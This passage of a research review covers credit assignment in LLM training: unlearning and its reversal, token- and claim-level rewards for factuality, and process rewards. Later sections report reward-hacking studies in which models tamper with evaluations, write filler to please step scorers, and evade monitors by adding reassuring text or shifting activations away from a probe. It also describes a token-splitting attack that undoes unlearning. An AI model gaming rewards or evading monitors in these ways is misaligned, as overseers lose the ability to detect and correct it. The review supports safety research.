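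Zhou and colleagues tested their word-selection method on news articles, using retain text. The model's score for reciting the forgotten articles fell from 56 to 29, but its score for answering questions about them fell only from 64 to 55. A model that had never read the articles scored 32 on the questions. Whole-text NPO with retain text lowered the question score to 45, with about the same performance on retained articles. Selecting words may be enough for a copyright complaint about recitation, but here it left most of the knowledge in place.

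### Hidden facts and removed facts

An unlearned model may have lost a fact or may only have stopped producing it. In mid-2024, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* gave researchers reason to suspect the second. It reported that fine-tuning on a small part of the unlearned text, or on public articles, restored much of what models seemed to have forgotten. But fine-tuning on forgotten text can teach a fact again, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the model had kept it.

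Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them and asked about the rest. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't help a model date an unrelated earthquake, so if it can date the earthquake after this fine-tuning, the date must have stayed in the weights.

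Fine-tuning brought accuracy on the untouched facts back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. A further test used a model built to conceal certain people's birthdays while still giving others. It answered 35% of the concealed ones correctly before fine-tuning and 83% after, so fine-tuning could reverse very selective hiding too.

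They also tried token selection in an appendix, taking the unlearning loss only on the year in sentences like "The WHO was founded in 1949". This made no significant difference for either gradient difference or training on false answers. Both methods used plain losses, and Yüce and colleagues later found that good labels did little with plain losses too.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning just before the experiment instead of during pretraining. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference, but remained high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase. Models also learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, so the benchmark may overstate the effectiveness of the gradient-based methods on which most token selection relies.

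Later work has mostly added to the doubts about unlearning. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning easily reversed unlearning, even with very little data or with data that had little to do with the forgotten text. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes an attack that needs no fine-tuning and instead splits the same question into unusual tokens, such as "Ska" and "gen" instead of "Skagen". Across five models and six editing and unlearning techniques, the attack bypassed the edit or unlearning 38.6% of the time on average.

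None of the four token-selection studies fine-tuned its unlearned models to see whether the facts came back. Wu and Zhou acknowledge this gap and worry that concentrating the update on a few tokens could leave traces an attacker could use. Yüce and colleagues' closest test places retained questions in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights. Repeating Deeb and Roger's year experiment with a saturated loss would take few resources and would help determine whether more targeted unlearning removes a fact or only hides it.

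## Rewarding claims and tokens to reduce false statements

Unlearning works on existing text, so a developer can search it in advance for the tokens that express a fact. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new text, so a checker has to find the false statements in every batch of answers.

The simplest method gives each answer one score. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about a company's accounts, and a checker finds that 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% of their claims are true. Under GRPO, which compares each answer with the group's average, every token of the best answer gets an advantage of about +1.41. The tokens in its false claims get the same advantage, so training makes them more probable. Every token of the worst answer gets about −1.41, although half of its claims are true.

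These mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, because false claims appear more often in low-scoring answers. But false text can be a very small part of an answer. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the open model Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions that come with source documents. On average, only 2.8% of an answer's tokens were false, yet nearly 95% of groups of eight answers contained at least one false claim. A penalty on the whole answer therefore falls mostly on text that isn't false.

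A stricter score is 1 for an answer with no false claims and 0 otherwise. If all eight answers contain an error, they all score 0, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. With any score of this kind, the model can also raise its score by making fewer claims.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for segments of a response instead of using a single score. To find toxic sentences, they measured how much each added sentence changed a toxicity score. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the segments and how they use judgments of those segments to update the model.

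### From a false claim to a penalty on one number

Li and colleagues' method, BALTO, first splits an answer into claims. A claim is the shortest statement that someone could check on its own. A language model takes the question, the source document and the answer, and checks each claim against the document. It labels a claim false if the document contradicts it or doesn't mention it. For each false claim, it also copies out the shortest piece of text responsible for the error. A program then finds that text in the answer and identifies the tokens it covers.

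In the paper's example, the false claim is that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", and BALTO penalises only "11.4%". If the language model can't isolate the error, BALTO penalises the whole claim.

Each token then gets one of three advantages:

A_t = −1 if the token makes a claim false

A_t = N⁻ / N⁺ if the token belongs to a supported claim

A_t = 0 otherwise

N⁻ is the number of false tokens in the answer, and N⁺ is the number of tokens in supported claims. If "11.4%" is four tokens long and the supported claims total 80 tokens, each supported token gets 4/80, or 0.05. The penalties add up to −4 and the rewards to +4, which Li and colleagues call balanced credit. In an answer with no false claims, every token gets 0, so the model can't gain by padding its answers with safe facts. The update follows GRPO, with these values replacing the single advantage for the whole answer.

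The penalty makes "11.4%" less probable after "total revenue declined by" and shifts the lost probability to other tokens at that position, ideally including the correct figure. Probabilities add up to 1 separately at each position, so the penalty doesn't directly move probability to supported tokens elsewhere. Li and colleagues therefore speak loosely when they describe the balanced credits as moving probability from false content to supported content. The rewards probably work by keeping the model from avoiding factual claims altogether, while the penalties discourage particular false ones.

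### Gains over one score, and what happens without balance

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval. An answer is faithful if it contains no false claims, and informative if it makes at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. The last column is the product of the two rates. FSPO, an earlier method, starts with one score per answer but reverses the score's sign for claims that don't match it, such as a false claim in a good answer.

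| Training | Text that receives the penalty | Faithful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.6% | Reference | 34.6% |
| One score: no false claims | Whole answer | 90.2% | 39.1% | 35.3% |
| One score: share of true claims | Whole answer | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9% |
| FSPO | Mainly false claims | 59.4% | 82.0% | 48.7% |
| BALTO | Wrong tokens | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| BALTO, wider penalty | Whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
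| BALTO, no reward for true claims | Wrong tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| BALTO, fixed reward of 1 | Wrong tokens | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4% |

BALTO made answers only slightly more faithful here than the better of the two single scores did, but noticeably more informative. On RAGTruth, a set of tasks based on supplied documents, the gain was in faithfulness, which rose from 92.0% to 98.4%, while informativeness fell by 2.7 points. Across both Qwen models and all three of the paper's datasets, BALTO's product was 1.0 to 6.7 points higher than the best single score's.

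On all three datasets, the unbalanced versions did worse than the score based on the share of true claims, so choosing the right tokens was not enough to improve on a single score. Without any reward for true claims, the model made fewer claims and still got more of its answers wrong than BALTO did. With a fixed reward of 1, the answer in the earlier example would get +80 for its supported tokens and −4 for its false ones. The model can most easily increase its reward by adding claims, and about half of the trained model's answers contained a false claim. Even halving BALTO's rewards for true claims lowered the product from 53.6% to 38.0%.

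Li and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. Failing to penalise 20% of the false tokens lowered the product to 48.7%, while labelling 20% of the supported tokens as false lowered it to 33.2%. They conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses, but the result doesn't mean that one false alarm is worse than one miss, because the two tests mislabelled very different numbers of tokens. In the earlier example, 20% of the false tokens is about one token, while 20% of the supported tokens is 16.

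However, the language model's false alarms are common enough to matter. When people checked its verdicts on 90 samples, about 19% of the claims it had judged false were supported. It was better at finding the wrong tokens within claims that were actually false, with a precision of 94.6% and a recall of 89.8%.

The same language model supplied the training labels and later measured faithfulness, so some of the improvement could come from learning to make errors that this model misses. Results from a separate judge model partly address this concern. On both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, the judge preferred the answers of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single score, the share of true claims, to BALTO's only 37.2% of the time. With the smaller Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, it preferred the single-score model's answers 57.7% of the time.

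Qwen3-4B also lost a lot of content. BALTO raised its faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval from 57.1% to 88.7%, but only 42.1% of its answers made as many claims as before. The product of these two rates was 37.3%, below the untrained model's 57.1%, and it also fell below the starting level on RAGTruth. The informativeness measure is somewhat harsh because it counts claims whether or not they are true, so a model that deletes a false claim without replacing it scores lower.

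Faithfulness here means agreement with the supplied document, even if the document is wrong. The third dataset, ConFiQA, deliberately uses documents that contradict real-world facts, and a model does well by repeating what they state. BALTO can reduce false statements about the world only if the developer supplies accurate documents.

Li and colleagues also argue that BALTO makes training more stable. They compare the variance of the summed gradient when the labels are fixed, assuming that the gradients of different tokens are not negatively correlated on average. If an answer has T tokens, BALTO is guaranteed a lower variance than a single score when

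N⁻ < √T / 2

At the average false-token share of 2.77%, BALTO is guaranteed to have lower variance only for answers shorter than about 326 tokens. This guarantee is conservative, so BALTO could also have lower variance in longer answers. In training on RAGTruth, its average gradient was 0.020, compared with 0.145 or more for the single-score methods, but smaller advantages would produce smaller gradients in any case.

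### Sentences, segments and tokens in preference training

BALTO can check each claim against a document. Most chatbot training instead uses a reward model, which gives the whole answer a single reward that doesn't indicate which part was better. Researchers have tried dividing this reward among sentences, phrases and tokens. Their tests measure general preference or task performance, and a well-written false claim can score well on a preference test.

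*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) defines a sentence's reward as the change it makes to the score of the answer so far:

reward of sentence i = score after sentence i − score after sentence i − 1

The model learns a separate weight for each sentence because, with equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel when added up, leaving only a score for the whole answer. It learns these weights from the same preference data as an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the model beat a whole-answer reward model by 2.7% on average. The paper argues against scoring single tokens because a token often has no clear meaning on its own and would be hard even for people to label.

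*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several units by training a reward model for each and using it to train Phi-3-mini. One unit was the segment, a short phrase. A new segment begins wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, because the tokens within a phrase are usually easier to predict than its first one. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model chose the trained Phi-3-mini's answers over a reference model's, and the AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

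| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.89% | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| Whole answer | 27.05% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 7.58 |

Segments did best on all three tests. The token-level reward model was inconsistent even within single words. In an answer about Buddhism, it gave a high reward to only some of the letters in words such as "Truths" and "meditation". In another answer, the segment model consistently gave low rewards to repetitive sentences, but the token model did not.

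The comparison is less informative about sentences, because Yin and colleagues also split the text at commas and colons, so many of their "sentences" were only clauses. Token rewards sometimes did better than one reward per answer. With a version of Llama-3-8B, token rewards raised the Arena-Hard score to 26.0%, compared with 18.7% for whole-answer rewards and 30.4% for segment rewards.

A reward model has to be trained on the unit it will score. When Yin and colleagues used a whole-answer reward model to score individual segments, Phi-3-mini's AlpacaEval score dropped to 14.39%, below its level before training. A reward model trained only to compare finished answers apparently scores unfinished ones inaccurately.

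*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used written criticism to choose the spans. GPT-4o reasoned about an answer, wrote a critique, and marked spans as good or bad based on the critique. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to do the same. During training, each token received a reward of +1 if it was in a good span, −1 if it was in a bad span, and 0 otherwise.

On summaries of Reddit posts, training with span rewards gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.291, where ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary PPO with one reward per summary gave 0.262. Dense token labels gave 0.196, almost the same as the 0.195 that supervised fine-tuning had achieved. The span labels covered about 30% of tokens. The dense labels covered about 70% and fell mainly on function words such as "of" and "the", which are seldom good or bad in themselves.

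Both versions updated the model token by token, so the size of the update doesn't explain the difference. They differed in which text received a label, how many labels there were and how accurate the labels were. The written reasoning also mattered: on programming problems, the full method solved 66.1% on average and PPO solved 62.5%, but using span labels made without the reasoning gave only 59.2%. A span is evidently not a good unit if the labeller has no clear reason for marking it.

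### Sentence rewards from word counts

Checking every sentence with a language model is slow. *BEYOND MATH AND CODE* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the check with a word count. Its method, CorVer, trains models to answer factual questions without any documents, and the main tests measure whether the answers are correct.

A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and a search index counts how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is one to four, 0 if it is five to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. The model being trained also receives a reward for the whole response, based on whether the final answer is correct and properly formatted.

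The count is a weak sign of truth. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. The method ignores the relation between the two names, so "Einstein died in Ulm" would probably earn a reward because many passages mention that Einstein was born there.

Even so, CorVer improved all six models tested on all five sets of questions. On two Qwen models it trained in less than a fifth of the time FSPO needed and was about 3.5 points more accurate. Fan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. These are the averages over the five sets for Llama-3.2-3B:

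| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 30.3% |
| Response reward only | 32.6% |
| Sentence rewards and formatting, without the correctness reward | 32.5% |
| Both, with sentence rewards averaged over the response | 35.5% |
| Both, with each sentence keeping its own reward | 37.7% |

Adding the word counts raised accuracy by 2.9 points even when every token received the same averaged value. Giving each sentence its own reward added another 2.2 points. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the extra information, and the rest from applying it to the right sentence. Combining the counts with the reward for correctness also helps correct errors caused by the counts, because a rare but true answer still earns the correctness reward.

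Most of these tests cover only the final answer. In a separate check of Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning, the share of supported facts rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, a much smaller gain in accuracy than for the final answers.

### Judging a claim and updating a token

The unit of labelling can be a claim while the unit of intervention is a few tokens. "11.4%" is true or false only as part of the claim about revenue, which a checker can compare with the document. Once the checker has found the claim false, training can target just the tokens in the number, because nothing else has to change.

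The results fit this explanation. Yin and colleagues got worse results when they tried to judge tokens directly, as did Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues got worse results when they judged a claim but penalised all of it, with the product on FinLLM-Eval falling from 53.6% to 38.6%. When a language model was already checking the claim, also having it find the wrong tokens added about 1% to training time.

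Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish dividing the criteria more finely from dividing the text more finely. A checklist can give detailed judgements that the developer then combines into one score, such as the share of true claims. For Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, switching to this score from the all-or-nothing score raised the product by 11.6 points, and moving from there to BALTO added 6.7. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking individual claims, even before the update became more precise. For Qwen3-4B on ConFiQA, however, the all-or-nothing score did better than the share of true claims.

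Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*S2T-RLHF*, 2026) tested a related idea in preference training by dividing the reward for a whole answer among sentences and then among tokens. They argue that assigning credit to very small units amplifies the noise in a preference score, and that a sentence is a steadier unit because people judge meaning at that level.

Their method first replaces each sentence with alternatives and watches how the reward model's score changes. From these changes it calculates each sentence's share of the reward, using a bargaining formula that keeps any one sentence from taking nearly everything. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens:

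token reward = whole-answer reward × sentence's share × token's share of the sentence

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same. In practice, the training program uses the shares to adjust the answer's overall advantage within fixed limits.

The two-level version did better than either level alone. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token-only version by 48.6% to 41.6%, with the rest tied. With a reward model as judge, the margins were smaller over the sentence-only version and slightly larger over the token-only version. Late in training, the token-only version had moved furthest from the original model. The evidence for smoother training is weak, because for every method the main measure of fluctuation had a reported spread larger than its average.

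These results support using a meaningful unit first and a smaller one afterwards. They don't show whether this reduces false statements, because Chen and colleagues measured preference and didn't check any claims. Their method also can't do what BALTO does with "11.4%", because it divides the whole answer's score without judging which sentences are false. The shares are never negative, so every sentence gets a reward with the same sign as the whole answer's. A false sentence in an answer with a positive score therefore still earns a positive reward, though perhaps a smaller one.

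Scoring individual claims also misses some faults. An answer about a drug might contain only true statements but leave out a dangerous interaction. BALTO would give every token in that answer an advantage of 0 because it contains no false claim to penalise. A developer who cares about omissions still needs to score the whole answer, just as CorVer needs to score whether the final answer is correct. If developers score the steps of a model's reasoning, the model can also learn to exploit the scores.

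## Scoring steps or whole attempts when models game the reward

A model sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and an outcome reward then reinforces the faulty steps along with the answer. Researchers developed process rewards, which score each step, partly to prevent this. But the step scores usually come from another model, which makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning favours text that exploits them. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Whether scoring each step makes reward hacking rarer depends on who does the scoring and how the training program combines the scores.

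### The case for judging steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct final answer came with at least one wrong step, which the paper calls trace error.

The choice of feedback made little difference to the final answers. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Trace error varied much more. It was 12.4% for a model that learned from final answers and saw only five worked examples, and 3.8% for the best model trained with step feedback. The trace error estimates are noisy. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both human raters had to agree on an error,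 and 22.8% if one was enough.

Reward models did not always need step labels to judge steps well. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict only whether the final answer would be right, and its predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the outcomes. Replacing the final-answer check with this reward model lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

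They were interested in trace error for safety reasons. A simple check catches a wrong answer but misses bad reasoning behind a right one. They also hoped that steps people can follow would make it easier to notice when a system uses deception to raise its score.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the only information the step labels added to a single label per solution was the position of the first error in wrong solutions. That information helped the step-level reward model pick correct solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution out of 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes. The two models had different training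 sets, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model trained on the same solutions.

Lightman and colleagues argue that process rewards are also safer, because they directly reward reasoning that people endorse. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped that the method could be both more capable and better aligned, but noted that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside mathematics.

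They also did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. When a reward model only selects among existing solutions, it can give high scores to errors already in them. In reinforcement learning, a flawed solution that scores highly becomes more probable, so the next batch contains more like it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit regularities in the scorer without reasoning any better.

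### Why adding up step scores rewards filler

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this reward gaming to the summing of step rewards. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. When people use step scores to choose among finished solutions, they usually take the lowest score or multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. Adding a step can raise the sum, but not the lowest score or the product.

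Suppose a scorer gives three steps 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8, where the third contains the mistake. The sum is 0.4. If the model adds two harmless filler steps worth 0.6 each, the sum rises to 1.6, while the minimum stays at −0.8. The table shows this invented example with the filler at the end. Its values are calculated before any comparison with other answers and without discounting later rewards.

| Step | Score | Credit under summing | Credit under the minimum rule |
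|---|---|---|---|
| First correct step | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Second correct step | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Mistake | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Filler | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Filler | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, even the mistake gets positive credit, because the scores for the filler after it outweigh the penalty. The scorer correctly identified the error, but summing loses that information.

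Cheng and colleagues propose the minimum rule in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing. The rule gives up some precision, since the two correct steps share the blame for the mistake. In practice, PURE multiplies each step's score by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T)

Here r_i is the step's score and T is a constant, set to 0.1. In the example, the mistake gets almost all the weight. The program can then add up the weighted scores as usual, so the rest of the training code doesn't need to change.

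They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a scorer built from Lightman and colleagues' labels. With summing, training collapsed at step 25. The model had learned to write the kind of planning text that the scorer liked and to skip the solution. By step 80 its average on five mathematics tests was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum rule, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30% as many steps. The best saved versions of the two models did equally well, with an average of 48.3. (The paper prints 49.3 for PURE, which does not match its five scores.)

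The minimum rule only delayed the hacking. At around training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The scorer rates each step of a reply using only the text up to that point, so it gave a polite opening a high score even though no solution followed.

Another failure occurred in a variant where the training program compared each answer's step scores with the average step score of the other answers, which put answers with many steps at a disadvantage. The model responded by writing its whole solution as one enormous step. Developers who score steps have to account for the model's control over where a step ends, which it doesn't have over documents in a pretraining corpus.

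Giving the model correct final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the late collapse. This mix also had the highest average, 53.3, although nearly all of the improvement came from one competition test, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Two other models also did best with the mix. Outcome checks can also fail. In a run with the process rewards doubled, the checker accepted some long, repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five steps of the first such answer.

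### Step scores for agents

An agent that takes dozens of actions seems to need step scores more than a model solving a word problem does, because a single score leaves so many actions undistinguished. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on editing film trailers. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and a final edit with sound and transitions called Fine Cut. One language model scored every turn, and a different one helped score the finished work. Each turn's advantage was

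A = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

with λ fixed at 0.5 in one run. In another run, λ stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, shrank to zero over the next ten, and remained there for the last 20.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts stopped by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
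| With process rewards, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With process rewards, decayed weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the model learned to inspect more footage and reason at greater length, which the turn scorer rewarded. It then kept inspecting until it ran out of budget, often without delivering an edit. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. Its score for choosing shots fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482 by the end.

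Fine Cut was the only task where process rewards helped even at a fixed weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Fine Cut attempts mix good and bad turns. A judge rated 35.8% of the untrained model's turns on Fine Cut as bad and 16.7% as good, while at most 12.4% were bad on any other task. When nearly every turn in an attempt is good or neutral, giving the whole attempt one score loses little information.

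Decaying the weight kept the early benefit and avoided most of the later harm. But Zhao and colleagues chose the timing after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and a developer without a reliable outcome score might not notice when that happens. The Fine Cut result also comes from only 26 test tasks.

They also tried a token-level method, which trained the model to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that had extra information. The model scored 0.277 overall when that information was a reference answer, slightly below the untrained model, and only 0.044 when it was advice on each turn. This method uses no reward, so its failure is weak evidence about token-level rewards.

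Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, made a closer comparison. Their method, iStar, needs no step labels. It trains a second model to prefer successful attempts to failed ones, then computes

step reward = β log (probability of the step under the second model / probability under the agent's previous version)

A step is one whole turn, including the reasoning and the action, and β is a constant. The second model keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, so it stays up to date as the agent's behaviour changes.

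In an online shopping task, an agent trained on outcomes alone succeeded 76.6% of the time. Computing rewards for each token raised this to 82.0%, and computing them for each step raised it to 89.1%. The order was the same in a box-pushing puzzle, at 85.9%, 89.1% and 93.0%. Token rewards did worse than step rewards, probably because they add noise that builds up over long attempts. Liu and colleagues ran each version in this comparison only once, and their three-run average for step rewards on the shopping task was lower, at 86.5%.

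In a variant of the same experiment that better isolates the unit of intervention, Liu and colleagues added the step rewards to the outcome reward, so each attempt had one combined score. Success on the shopping task was 81.3%, so more than half of the gain over outcome-only training depended on giving each step its own credit.

### Penalties for actions a program can check

A fixed program can also score steps. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) argue that a program can rarely detect whether an agent is making progress but can often detect that it has just broken a rule, for example by phoning a customer outside business hours. Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a penalty on the tokens of the offending action. Because a program applies the rules, the agent has no learned judge to persuade.

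They tested this on command-line tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, penalising destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 per attempt with the outcome reward alone to 0.66 with the penalty. The trained agent took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about four, so it wasn't avoiding risk simply by doing less. Success rates were too close to tell apart, at 12.2% for outcome-only training and 9.7% with the penalty. Both rates are too low to show whether a capable agent would keep its abilities.

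A penalty can also provide a signal when the outcome reward gives none. If an attempt's total reward is O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ is the score for its actions, the variance within a group of attempts is

Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, so GRPO's only training signal comes from differences in Φ. *VeriGate* uses step scores only in cases like this, when the outcome check gives no useful signal.

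The formula also helps explain how a penalty can go wrong. If the agent never succeeds, the highest-scoring attempts are those that break the fewest rules, and the safest of these do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward entirely, success fell to zero in every run. Their full method also rewards the permitted alternative to each forbidden action and starts with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. They warn against penalising a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none.

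Rewarding partial progress helped only where the agent could make some. In theorem proving, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in 4.4 rounds of training when it was credited for each completed part of a proof, compared with 7.0 rounds when only the outcome was rewarded. In software repair, the natural measure of progress was the share of tests passed, but early attempts passed none, so it never distinguished one attempt from another.

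### Partial credit does not locate the error

The share of tests passed is a finer score than pass or fail, but it is still one score for the whole attempt, like the share of true claims in an answer. If a program earns 3 points for passing all ten tests, partial credit gives a program that passes six 1.8 points instead of none. Every token in that program still gets the same advantage, including those in the line with the bug.

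*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested partial credit on programming problems where the model could also get full marks by tampering with the evaluation. Reward hacking became dominant slightly later than with all-or-nothing scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the model ended up cheating about as much.

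Partial credit delayed cheating because it raises the average score of honest attempts, so the first attempts that cheat get a smaller advantage. The delay was small because full marks for cheating still beat partial marks for an honest failure. Making the problems easier worked better, because the model could then earn full marks honestly more often. Cheating took over in all of the unmonitored runs on the hardest set of problems, but in only 60% of those on the easiest.

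### Penalising flagged attempts

A developer can leave the task reward as it is and add a monitor that reads each attempt and flags cheating. The simplest response to a flag is to lower the score of the whole attempt, which requires no judgement about which tokens were at fault. But this makes the monitor part of the reward, so an attempt that cheats undetected now scores higher than one that is caught.

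*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* demonstrates the problem in an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The puzzles allowed several ways of cheating, and the monitor detected only one of them. Without intervention, the model cheated in the detectable way on most attempts. When the experimenters penalised flagged attempts, the model completely stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

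The experimenters deliberately chose tasks and monitors where penalties fail, so the 26% figure does not estimate how often this happens in practice. Wong and colleagues used monitors closer to those a company might deploy. One was a large language model that judged the answers, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in cheating. The model added reassuring explanations to its code when trained against the judge. With the probe, it first found cheats that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe stopped responding.

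A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random mistakes leave the model no pattern to learn. The distinction between random and systematic errors also matters for filters, but systematic errors do more harm in reinforcement learning because the model drifts toward whatever the monitor misses.

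Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also increased the pressure to evade the monitor. At the highest setting, where the penalty varied with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers that the monitor did not flag. More capable judges remained more reliable during training, even though all the judges had similar accuracy beforehand.

Dropping flagged attempts avoids using the monitor's output in the reward. With the probe, this completely prevented the shift in internal activations, though in some runs the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every attempt that met their definition of cheating, four runs in ten still ended in cheating. Their definition left out attempts in which the model tampered with the evaluation but also gave a correct solution, and attempts in which the tampering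 failed. The model kept learning to tamper from these attempts.

Here the whole attempt was too coarse a unit. An RLVP-style penalty on the act of tampering would presumably have covered the attempts that the definition missed, but it would only work for kinds of tampering that the developer had thought of.

### Changing where the model learns from flagged attempts

The arithmetic experiment also tested a method called GRAFT, which keeps the whole attempt as the unit and does not change its reward. It applies gradient routing, described earlier for pretraining, to two small sets of new parameters. Flagged attempts update only the first set, unflagged attempts update both, and the developer deletes the first set after training.

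Before the deletion, the model cheated in the recognised way on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. The routing was necessary for this result. When the experimenters let every attempt update both sets and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

The kinds of cheating the monitor could not recognise never became common, even before the deletion. The experimenters suggest that the model already earned full reward by the recognised method and so gained little by trying others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some smaller tests the model used both kinds throughout training and the deletion still removed most of the cheating. Absorption, in which the designated parameters also learn from similar unlabelled text, may contribute, but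 the experimenters describe their evidence for it as weak.

GRAFT often performs somewhat worse on the intended task than a penalty does. Honest attempts update both sets of parameters, so deleting the removable set can also remove useful skills. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, it has no honest ones to learn from. The method normally includes extra practice with the removable set switched off, on tasks where the model can't cheat. Leaving out this practice made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles, but it reduced performance almost to zero in two of six toy tasks.

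A larger test used ordinary fine-tuning on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. The monitor had labelled a random fifth of the cheating attempts. When a prompt explicitly told the models to cheat, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without such a prompt, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, so GRAFT had little room to improve. The experimenters point out that refusing to cheat on request also has a drawback, because the model is then disobeying its user.

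### When a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

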